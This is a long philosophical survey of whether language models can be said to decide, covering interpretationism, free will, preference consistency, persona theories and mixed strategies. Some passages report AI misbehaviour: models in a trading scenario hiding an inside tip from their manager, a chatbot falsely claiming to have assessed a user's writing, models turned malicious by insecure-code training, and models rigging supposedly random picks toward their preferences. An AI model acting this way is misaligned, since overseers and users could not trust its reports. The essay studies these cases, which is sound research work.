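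Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans". They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that having some mental capacities implies having others. Anything that reliably answers questions has knowledge, and therefore beliefs. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions involve goals. Something that can select actions to reach its goals can reason about what to do, so on this argument it is not odd to say that ChatGPT decides.

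Cappelen and Dever reject the reply that a model is "just autocomplete". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it would be wrong to conclude that it is *just* that and has no value. They also deny that blunders show that a model has no mind, because small children, who have minds, give irrelevant answers and make things up.

Cappelen and Dever acknowledge, though, that a sceptic can argue in reverse that if a model has no intentions, it performs no actions and so has not really answered the question. The argument therefore depends on the starting observations. Cappelen and Dever defend these by saying that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker. But people built that record with humans, animals and household objects, and it may not carry over to something that talks like a person but has no body. Cappelen and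 Dever reply that people also recognise minds in very strange fictional creatures. That isn't much of a test, because the author has usually told the reader which creatures can think.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a case in which ChatGPT confidently assured a user named Guinzburg that it was assessing her writing, although it was not retrieving the texts. Cappelen and Dever include among their observations that ChatGPT reads over a user's work and suggests improvements. Someone who relied on that observation in this case would have wrongly predicted comments based on the texts.

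### Free will as a checklist

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies Dennett's method to free will. On this view, a system has free will in a practical sense if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with goals, alternatives and control.

To check whether a system has goals, you ask whether beliefs and desires explain its behavior better than its low-level workings do. Contradictory answers to different users would be evidence against that explanation, because they suggest that the system has no stable belief.

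List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. This matters for computers, where alternatives seem harder to find because the seed determines even the random draw. Only one action can follow from the complete state of the refund agent's computer, but several remain possible if we fix only what matters to an explanation in terms of goals, such as the request, the refund policy and the available tools. The test is whether the best explanation describes the system as selecting among those actions.

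Control requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the goal, and that it would act that way again with the same goal in similar circumstances. List's example is someone who raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. An engineer could test an agent for control by changing the goal to see whether the action changes, then restoring the goal and varying irrelevant details to see whether the action stays the same.

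The one-in-fifty denial fails the second part, because in the other 49 runs the same goal leads to a different action. Looking up the order, which happens in nearly two-thirds of runs, is a borderline case, and taking one of the three sensible actions passes easily. An agent can therefore control broadly what it does without controlling every step. Kokko argues that List's account doesn't resolve a related objection, that indeterminism amounts to randomness and a loss of control.

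The philosopher Frank Martela used the checklist in 2025 to argue that agents built on language models have "functional free will". According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, an entity has this kind of free will if observing it shows that we need to postulate free will to understand it. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* names Martela's two test cases, which are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. Martela argues that both meet all three conditions. The drone is weak evidence because its behaviour is made up, so nobody can test whether the stance would have predicted it. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* describes Martela's control condition as requiring actions that are not random. Read strictly, that would exclude any agent that samples its words, so List's two-part test is more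 useful here.

Neither philosopher thinks that free will of this kind is enough for moral responsibility. List says that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* says that List conflates functional autonomy with responsibility, but List's paper explicitly separates the two. Passing the checklist would support "decided" in the middle sense but would not refute Keshet's denial of the strong sense.

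### Thermostats and hidden workings

One objection is that this test is too easy to pass. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it "wants" the room at 20°C, "believes" that it is at 18°C and therefore turns on the heating. Such predictions are reliable, yet few people would say that a thermostat makes choices.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires under interpretationism. List sets a higher bar by requiring the description in terms of choice to explain *more* than the alternative. A thermostat fails because "It switches on below 20°C" is simpler and predicts equally well. List says that the chess computer fails too, since a fixed rule takes it from each position to the next. This is surprising because the chess computer is Dennett's favourite example, and List partly withdraws the verdict in a footnote, which says that the explanation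 may still be about choosing if stating the rule requires mentioning how the program rates positions. Any serious chess program rates positions, so it arguably passes.

By List's standard, whether a system makes choices depends partly on which explanations people can manage. A language model also follows a fixed rule up to the random draw, but the rule contains billions of numbers, and nobody can use it to predict an answer without running it. *The intentional stance, LLMs edition*, a forum post, says that the design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary software but not for chat models, because their output is practically indistinguishable from a person's. The difficulty of prediction is a better reason to go beyond the design stance, since a recording also sounds like a person and the design stance is enough to explain it.

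Another objection, close to Keshet's reason for rejecting the stance, is that successful prediction shows nothing about what happens inside. This is compatible with Dennett's 1971 paper, which claims only that the ascription works. Cappelen and Dever, who want to attribute real minds, treat behaviour as evidence. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't clear him. Likewise, a thought experiment about a machine that talks without understanding shows only that the evidence *could* mislead. List similarly notes that a driving licence is a good sign that someone can drive, even though the ability doesn't consist in having one.

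But if behaviour is only evidence, evidence from inside a model could outweigh it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal evidence isn't enough by itself either. Before researchers can call a pattern in a network a belief, they need to show that it functions as one, which requires studying what the model does.

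### Do models' preferences stay the same?

The most damaging objection to this view comes from experiments. Knowing what someone wants helps you predict what they will do only if they still want it when you ask differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gave four models a series of forced choices and found that a minor change to the prompt's format could often flip the answer.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences make sense across related cases. They turned each outcome they took from *Utility Engineering* into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. In an example from MINT, the lab that ran the study, the bottom rung is a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people had 35 of them revised, and 100 of the 146 passed checks by GPT-5.5.

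The models then compared every rung with each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed in half the trials. A coherent model should choose a better rung over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. A model that prefers rung 4 to rung 3, rung 3 to some alternative, and that alternative to rung 4 has circular preferences. The table shows how often the seven win rates rose or stayed level from each rung to the next.

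| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every time, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Size alone did not reliably help.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues admit that the test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole set of seven results. Seven different win rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, so even 25.3% is far above chance. But the test can also be too lenient. A model that always picked the first option would win exactly half the trials on every rung, and this flat line would pass.

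The trials used temperature zero, so the random draw does not explain these results. Chawla and colleagues also ruled out random noise around a single ranking. If a model with such a ranking picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Every combination of model and dataset they tested broke this rule by more than chance would explain.

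Results look much better when the form of the question stays the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the others, with 94.4% accuracy across seven models. However, the preferences did not work as incentives. This is a serious gap, because we normally expect people to try harder for things they want.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes in five different ways. Of the preference signal specific to a model, 87.6% depended on the method. It would take about 38 methods to reach the reliability that researchers usually require for judging individual cases. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found a similar result with numerical valuations from six models. Changing the type of question sometimes reversed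 which offer a model preferred, although the study covered only three domains and did not test people for comparison.

Defenders of the stance can say that some of these shifts are not changes of preference. In a yes/no question, "no" is a verdict, a word and often the last option listed. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates these three factors and concludes that the bias does not reflect a shift in moral judgement. That may save the idea that a model has a stable moral view, but it doesn't help users much, because the answer they get still depends on the wording.

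A better defence is to study choices that have consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the "revealed" choices in *Alignment Revisited* were hypothetical, such as steering an imaginary trolley. They had 20 models choose between real tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models' preference for shorter versions tended to be stronger for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. More capable models had fewer circular preferences.

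The patterns appeared even though the choices were sampled at temperature 1. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. In one of the clearest results, all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On the study's pooled scale, a model would choose an otherwise similar question instead about six times in seven. Someone who knows this can predict what models will tend to avoid, but may still get a particular choice wrong if the options appear in a different order.

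## The view that a character decides, not the model

Some researchers think of a language model much as they would a novelist, whose books can contain both cowards and heroes. Nobody would try to discover a novelist's own wishes by averaging those of the characters, but the experiments on preferences relied on the assumption that each model has one set of preferences to find. On these researchers' view, it can be right to say that a chatbot decided to refuse, as long as "chatbot" means the assistant who speaks in the text and not the network that produced it, which decided nothing.

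### How a draw can select a character

In *Simulators*, a September 2022 forum post, Janus pointed out that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, doesn't seem to pursue goals of its own consistently across prompts, but behaves as if it had goals when given the right prompt. Janus therefore called the network a simulator and the characters it generates "simulacra", only some of which have goals.

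Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this to chatbots. A chatbot's text typically opens with a preamble, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant. A network trained to continue human writing then produces what such an assistant would plausibly say. Suppose the network's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it outputs that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that the network is playing a well-informed person from 2018 who believes this, rather than that the network itself believes it.

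On this view, a chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre than a scripted actor, who studies one part in advance. The text so far usually fits many characters, and each new token makes some of them less likely.

For example, suppose the text before a borderline request makes it 70% likely that the assistant is cautious and 30% likely that it is obliging. A cautious assistant would begin its reply with "I can't" nine times in ten and "I can" once in ten, and an obliging one would do the reverse. The probability that the reply begins with "I can't" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

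| Token drawn | Probability | Cautious assistant, after the draw | Obliging assistant, after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| can | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

If the word drawn is "can", the user is now probably talking to the obliging assistant. It is hard to explain the word by that character's decision, because a decision-maker normally exists before the decision, and here the word helped to settle which character was speaking. The explanation works better for the rest of the answer, which the obliging assistant's character helps to predict.

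### Authors and their characters

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), compares the network to an author. In one example story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. An early version of Claude, trained only to predict text, continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, the network needed some representation of what David wanted. We can sensibly say that David decided to protect his own ambitions, although he exists only in a few lines of text.

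According to Marks and colleagues, later training refines one such character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter public statement, mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. There is no obvious reason to train a chatbot to say this, but a character modelled on human shopkeepers might say it.

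Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a client's program is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the requests openly asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect, since doing what a client asks is not a sign of malice. We would not expect this difference if the network had only picked up bad coding habits.

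But the comparison with an author has a weakness, because authors decide what their characters do. If the network were like a novelist, the decision would belong to the network.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) examines this view using a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court, but he could predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to play the queen convincingly. Roberta's psychology also explains what happens when she stops playing to argue about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind as well.

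Keeling and Street see nothing in a chatbot that could plausibly take Roberta's place. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued them as if they were part of a computer file. If a hidden agent had been playing the Assistant, one might have expected it to show itself here. Keeling and Street conclude that the character itself plausibly has a mind. They rely on the interpretationist view that successful prediction is what counts toward having one. Someone who rejects that view could accept everything they say about Roberta and still conclude that a chatbot conversation contains only one mind, the user's.

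Some outputs don't fit any character well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who answers "no" to apparent trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. That may be right, but an account that attributes sensible outputs to the character and strange ones to faulty writing is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

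### What a user is talking to

If a character decides, it should be possible to say which character it is and how long it lasts. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it really has the belief. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) quotes Chalmers's remark that these states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them.

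Chalmers then asks what the quasi-agent is. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out the candidates he considers and develop a version of the last one in the table.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The fixed design and weights | It stays the same throughout a conversation, and behaves very differently in different ones |
| Hardware | The chips that run the model | A conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many users |
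| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever chips | The service may switch to another model partway through |
| Thread | A chain of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far | The character can change while the thread continues |
| Character within a conversation | The part of a conversation in which one character is active | A new character starts with access to the old one's history |

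Chalmers prefers the thread. Congdon objects that one instruction to play a villain can reverse all of a thread's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than states of mind.

Beckmann and Butlin's partial answer is that roles are often shallower than the character underneath. They cite work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but a model pushed deeper into the part did not. Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a Llama model that was told to play an engineer and, when asked directly, said it was a large language model but also an engineer. So there can be a character within a character, and "Voldemort threatened me, but the assistant refused to help with the poison" might correctly describe a single conversation.

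The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character is an illusion, because successive steps of a conversation may run in different data centres with little more than the transcript to connect them. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on the open model Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which it had drifted into claiming to be conscious. As a network reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token and draws on them later. Beckmann and Butlin shifted the stored results for the model's own past replies towards the usual assistant character, without changing the transcript. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. A reader's imagination could not produce this difference. The test is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a character leaves traces inside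 the network that affect what comes next.

### The case of Alpha

A well-known experiment cast GPT-4 as an investment manager at an invented firm. The model received an inside tip about a merger, traded on it, and then often hid the tip from its manager, Amy. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, repeated the set-up with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In some versions the prompt told the trader, Alpha, that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns. If Alpha tells Amy that it had no inside information, who decided to deceive her?

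Shkolnikov warns against assuming that a model developed a deceptive strategy by itself, when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. He calls this error "emergence misattribution". One form of it is to treat the objective of a role the model is playing as the model's own. He compares the model to a person told to read out a misleading script, who may deceive a listener without having come up with the deception.

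Shkolnikov's experiments measured how strongly the models favoured the concealing answer before an answer was drawn. They favoured it more when Amy did not already know about the tip, by 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, as one would expect if the aim were to mislead her. But when he phrased the question negatively, the differences shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

With positively phrased questions, the profit objective increased concealment even when hiding the tip would lose money. If the objective explained the concealment, it should have made Alpha more honest in those cases. Giving Gemma the objective increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. The figures for Qwen were 9 and 4. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell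 below standard. One possible explanation is that talk of maximising returns leads the network to fill in a personality the prompt didn't specify, that of a ruthless trader who hides things whether or not it pays.

The comparison with a script is fair when the prompt supplies the lie. In one condition, Shkolnikov told Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only the objective and a reason to hide the tip. But a model that conceals the tip without that instruction is more like an employee who lies after the boss demands higher profits. We would still say that the employee decided to lie, even though the boss supplied the goal. People get many of their goals from parents and employers, so we cannot tell who made a decision just from where the goal came from.

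"Alpha decided to hide the tip" is therefore a reasonable description in the middle sense, if the network represented the options and something in its processing evaluated them for Alpha. That would not show that the model wants profits, a claim someone could test by giving the same model the role of a compliance officer.

### If only one character is left

Companies try to train their models to stay in the Assistant character. Beckmann and Butlin note that if this training succeeded completely, each model would contain only one character, and the view that minds belong to characters would no longer differ from the view that they belong to models.

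In the earlier example, if the cautious assistant starts out 99% likely instead of 70%, it is still about 92% likely after an unexpected "can". The draw then has little effect on who is speaking and mainly selects what a known speaker does. But the original puzzle returns, because the same cautious assistant would have refused in nine runs out of ten. Attributing the one exception to "the Assistant" instead of "the model" doesn't make it any more of a decision.

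The character and the model already show signs of merging. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models without the later training, but warned that this training might break down the distinction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user's* message in which the user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would get a probability puzzle, and if tails, it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it generally favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas the version without later training typically gave each result about a 50% chance. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text even when the user was speaking. Marks and colleagues say that the network may have taken on these preferences itself, or that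 the Assistant's traits may carry over into other voices.

The distinction would still matter if a model switched between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its makers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he denied knowing about them. The system would then withhold information without any character deciding to, so even a complete understanding of Alice and Bob would not reveal the problem.

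### When the character sends an e-mail

David's lukewarm reference harms nobody, because Linda doesn't exist. But a chatbot connected to an e-mail account can affect real people. Congdon mentions a recent case in which Claude sent appreciative e-mails to famous computer scientists.

Some philosophers nevertheless treat such characters as fictions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, understands conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that the network generates fictional characters but does not have their mental states, so researchers should distinguish the network's properties from the characters'. The gratitude in Claude's e-mails may be fictional in this way, but the e-mails are still real, just as an actor who signs a real cheque in character has still paid someone, whatever the character's reasons were.

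Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot acts but "doesn't act *for itself*", though they concede that the difference starts to look moot once the chatbot can use e-mail or a bank account. A user tricked into sending real money loses it even if the chatbot was only playing the role of a swindler.

It also matters who connected the role to the account. Shkolnikov says that in the Hugging Face break-in, the task prompt supplied the objective, while the surrounding software kept calling the model and feeding back the results. He sees the break-in as strong evidence of dangerous capability, but not of malice in the models. Similarly, the assistant in the refund system can deny a claim only because a company let its text block payment.

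## The view that the choice lies in the odds

A company might tell its staff to check one refund claim in fifty by hand, and to choose the claims at random so that cheats cannot guess which ones. Somebody decided on the rate of one in fifty, and the random selection only carries out that decision, without anyone deciding to check a particular claim. Perhaps a language model decides in the same way, by setting the odds of "can't" and "can" before a random draw picks the word.

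Researchers have long studied this kind of decision in game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best move depends on what others do.

### Matching pennies

Alice and Bob each choose which side of a coin will face up, then put their coins down at the same time. If the sides match, Alice wins $1 from Bob; otherwise, Bob wins $1 from Alice.

Suppose Alice shows heads 60% of the time and Bob notices. If he shows tails every time, he wins six rounds in ten and gains $0.20 a round on average. In general, if she shows heads with probability $p$, Bob gains $2p - 1$ a round by showing tails and $1 - 2p$ by showing heads. One of these is positive unless $p$ is one half. So Alice's only safe plan is a mixed strategy, which fixes the odds of each action and leaves the action to chance. When both players mix evenly, neither can gain by changing plan alone, which game theorists call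 a Nash equilibrium.

The right odds are harder to guess when the prizes are unequal. Joshua Foster of Western University uses the following game in *Do Language Models Mix?*, with neutral letters in place of coins. Alice still wants to match and Bob still wants to differ.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows heads | Alice $80, Bob $10 | Alice $10, Bob $20 |
| Alice shows tails | Alice $10, Bob $20 | Alice $20, Bob $10 |

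In equilibrium, each player's odds make heads and tails equally good for the other. If Alice shows heads with probability $p$, Bob expects $10p + 20(1-p)$ from heads and $20p + 10(1-p)$ from tails, which are equal only at $p = 1/2$. If Bob shows heads with probability $q$, Alice expects $80q + 10(1-q)$ from heads and $10q + 20(1-q)$ from tails, which are equal only at $q = 1/8$. With a top prize of $20 instead of $80, both players would show heads half the time, so the bigger prize changes only Bob's odds. Alice doesn't show heads more often to pursue the $80, because Bob would then show tails and she would mostly get $10. She averages $18.75 a round in equilibrium, compared with $10 if she always shows heads and Bob knows it.

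*Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), has a similar example about a night guard who may fall asleep and an officer who may inspect. With the first set of payoffs, the guard sleeps half the time and the officer inspects half the time. A much harsher punishment doesn't make the guard sleep any less in equilibrium, but it cuts inspections to about one night in thirteen. Giving the *officer* a large reward for catching the guard reduces sleeping to 10%.

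### Does anyone choose a mixture?

These solutions are odd because each player's mixing leaves the other with no reason to mix. If Bob mixes evenly in the original game, Alice wins half the rounds whatever she does. Bob, in turn, could show the same side every time and expect the same winnings, provided Alice is certain to keep tossing her coin. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) describes players at equilibrium as "just passive servants of chance". Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, ask why a player should settle on exactly the odds that leave the opponent indifferent.

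Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that game theorists define a strategy as a plan of action but don't always use the term that way. Mixed strategies are one of his three examples. In his view, an equilibrium strategy also includes the considerations that make the plan a good one. According to the later lecture notes, children who play matching pennies with their fingers usually act on a guess about the other child or try to mislead them. Tax authorities do audit at random, but they want taxpayers to know this and they care which rate they use, whereas a player at equilibrium is indifferent.

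John Harsanyi had proposed a different reading in 1973, in which nobody needs to toss a coin. Suppose Alice slightly prefers heads on some days and tails on others, for reasons Bob can't see. If Bob is equally likely to show either side, her small preference decides her move. She has a definite best move every day, but if her preferences split evenly, Bob faces the same odds as if she had tossed a coin. Hendon and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their players think in steps ("he'll expect heads, so I'll show tails, but then he'll..."). They stop at a moment nobody can predict and play whatever looks best at that point, so the mixture is an outside observer's forecast of what they will do.

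Osborne and Rubinstein find Harsanyi's reading hard to accept, because people usually give reasons for what they do, and on his reading an irrelevant detail determines their choice. If a manager's behaviour depends on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could destabilise the equilibrium.

If Harsanyi is right about most cases, the odds in those cases describe what onlookers can predict, and nobody has decided on them. That would count against the idea that a system can decide by fixing odds, but it doesn't cover every case. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines Harsanyi's approach with the older idea that people mix to hide their intentions. It supposes that each player thinks the opponent might find out their strategy, which gives Alice a reason to mix evenly. She loses $0.20 a round if Bob discovers that she is playing 60 to 40, but nothing if he discovers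 that she is playing 50 to 50.

People also mix their choices when they have nothing to hide. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people twenty copies of the same choice at once, and a sizable share gave different answers to different copies. They did this in games and when deciding alone, sometimes even when one option was plainly better. Icard explains in *Why Be Random?* that a familiar view in decision theory permits random choice only between options that look equally attractive. Some of these people broke that rule, but they still selected the mixture themselves.

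It seems reasonable to say that someone decided on the odds if they could have set different ones and had a purpose in choosing the ones they did. The company that checks one claim in fifty meets this standard, and so does a careful poker player who bluffs now and then.

### The same formula for commuters

Psychologists and economists model people's choices with the same softmax formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, so the formula doesn't by itself rule out choosing.

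In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight for the chooser, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Luce's rule is exactly softmax when $w_i = e^{z_i/T}$. In the borderline request example, the weights of "can't", "can" and "might" were 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Luce's rule implies that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available. When trimming removed "might", "can't" remained about 2.7 times as likely as "can".

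People don't always follow Luce's rule. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The rule gives each option a probability of one third, but the commuter will probably still drive half the time and take a bus the other half.

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula from an assumption that sounds much less random, that each commuter takes whichever option they value most. Part of that value depends on things the researcher can't see, such as a heavy bag or a dislike of crowds. If this unseen part follows a Gumbel distribution, softmax gives the share of commuters taking each option. McFadden's team used this approach to forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, the new rail system around San Francisco. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. Marketing researchers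 use the same kind of model to study which brand of coffee shoppers buy.

Fitting Luce's rule does not show whether anyone is choosing. The rule fits commuters and shoppers, who make choices, but it also fits a loaded die that lands on six half the time, with a weight of 5 for six and 1 for each other face.

McFadden's derivation also suggests another way to build a sampler. The program could add a separate random amount from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score, then pick the token with the highest total. The chance of getting "can" would still be 0.245. A sampler that computes probabilities can be described as setting odds of 0.665 for "can't" and 0.245 for "can", which the random draw then follows. The Gumbel sampler can be described as ranking "can't" first, with noise sometimes changing the ranking. We can't determine mathematically which description is right, because both procedures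 give identical probabilities.

The random part of a commuter's choice may stand for a good reason to drive, such as a heavy bag, but in a language model it is a number that has nothing to do with the request.

### A virus that "decides"

Biologists also talk about decisions in systems that seem to act at random. Lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, can either copy itself many times and burst the cell, or insert its DNA into the bacterium's own and lie dormant for generations. Biologists call this the lysis–lysogeny decision. Even when the infected bacteria are genetically identical and kept under the same conditions, some burst and others survive with the virus inside.

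For years a common explanation for whether a virus lay dormant in a bacterium or burst it was chance in the chemistry of the cell. A few molecules of certain viral proteins can change the outcome, and the timing of their production is partly random. In 2008 François St-Pierre and Drew Endy sorted bacteria by size before infecting them and found that the virus lay dormant more often in smaller cells and burst larger ones more often, plausibly because the same amount of viral protein is more concentrated in a small cell. Size explained only part of the variation. In 2010 Lanying Zeng and colleagues explained more of it by following individual viruses. When several viruses infect one cell, each seems to commit individually to dormancy or to bursting the cell, and the cell normally survives with dormant virus only if all of them commit to dormancy.

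For lambda, "decision" means that a mechanism settles which of two programmes will run, in a way that depends on conditions in the cell. That is a bit more than a coin toss does, but it doesn't require the virus to represent and evaluate both options, and nobody thinks that lambda deliberates.

The case is a warning about the word "random", because some of the apparent chance was really a difference between cells that nobody had measured. We can't expect a similar discovery about a sampler, because engineers already know that the generator's next number determines the draw.

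### What models do when asked to randomise

If a language model can decide by setting odds, it should be able to set them when it has a reason to. Foster tested this on three open models that he ran himself (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models played the unequal version of matching pennies in both roles, with a fresh conversation for every decision. Foster varied Alice's top prize, the base prize, the letters that stood for the options and the order in which they appeared.

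When the models reasoned before answering, they made the tempting mistake of favouring heads as Alice. With the largest top prize, they showed heads in 95% to 99.7% of replies, although the equilibrium rate is 50%. People played similarly in the experiment that Foster's game comes from, choosing heads 96% of the time. Bob's equilibrium rate for heads is 12.5%, and none of the models matched that either.

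Some results looked like mixing but came from the order in which the options were listed. When the prizes for matching on heads and tails were equal, Gemma, playing Alice, showed heads in exactly half of its 1,440 replies. It chose the first option listed every time, and Foster had listed heads first in half of them.

In all 16 of the Gemma replies that Foster read closely, the model worked out the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single option. One reply noted that the model would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

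In a second task, Foster removed the opponent and told the models which odds to use, such as choosing J with probability 1/4. With reasoning on, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies with unequal odds. GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) had found a similar gap in older models, which understood probabilities but struggled to sample from them. Foster also found that showing the models their earlier choices made the later ones too regular. Asked for ten choices at even odds, Gemma produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 sequences, whereas a fair coin would do so in about 12.

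Then Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the second task, all six came close to the odds he had asked for. Gemma chose the less likely letter 663 times, while perfect mixing would average 666. In the game, though, the models could choose whether to use the tool. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and an opponent who had studied its choices could not clearly profit from them. Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions when Alice's top prize was above its lowest level. Against Gemma and three of the other models, an opponent could gain an estimated 4% to 14% over the equilibrium payoff.

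These results count against the idea that a model decides by setting the probabilities of its tokens. The software drew tokens at random throughout, but a model told to choose J one time in four did not choose it at that rate. If the model had settled on a mixture, its sampler wasn't carrying it out. The idea works much better for a model with the tool, because the model can adopt a rule such as "below 0.25 means J", get a number from the tool and follow the rule, as the refund company does. But the odds that matter are then those in the rule, which are separate from the sampler's.

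### Fixing the rule after the toss

A rule like this works only if it is in place before the random number is drawn. Elster makes the same point about coin tosses, where somebody must first settle which option goes with heads.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they gave the models two of the activities and asked them to pick one "completely at random" for a group of friends who couldn't agree on a plan. GPT-5.5 still picked activities it had rated highly far more often than those it had rated low. The correlation between its ratings and its picks was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match.

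Giving GPT-5.5 access to a clock that reports the time to a millionth of a second reduced the correlation to 0.53. The last digit of such a clock is effectively random, and the model checked the clock every time. However, it often decided how to interpret the digits only after seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it took an even number to mean the first option, which was the mountain. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, but the model used a different rule that selected the mountain. With a coin-flip tool, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14, perhaps because heads so obviously means the first option that the model has little room to reinterpret the result.

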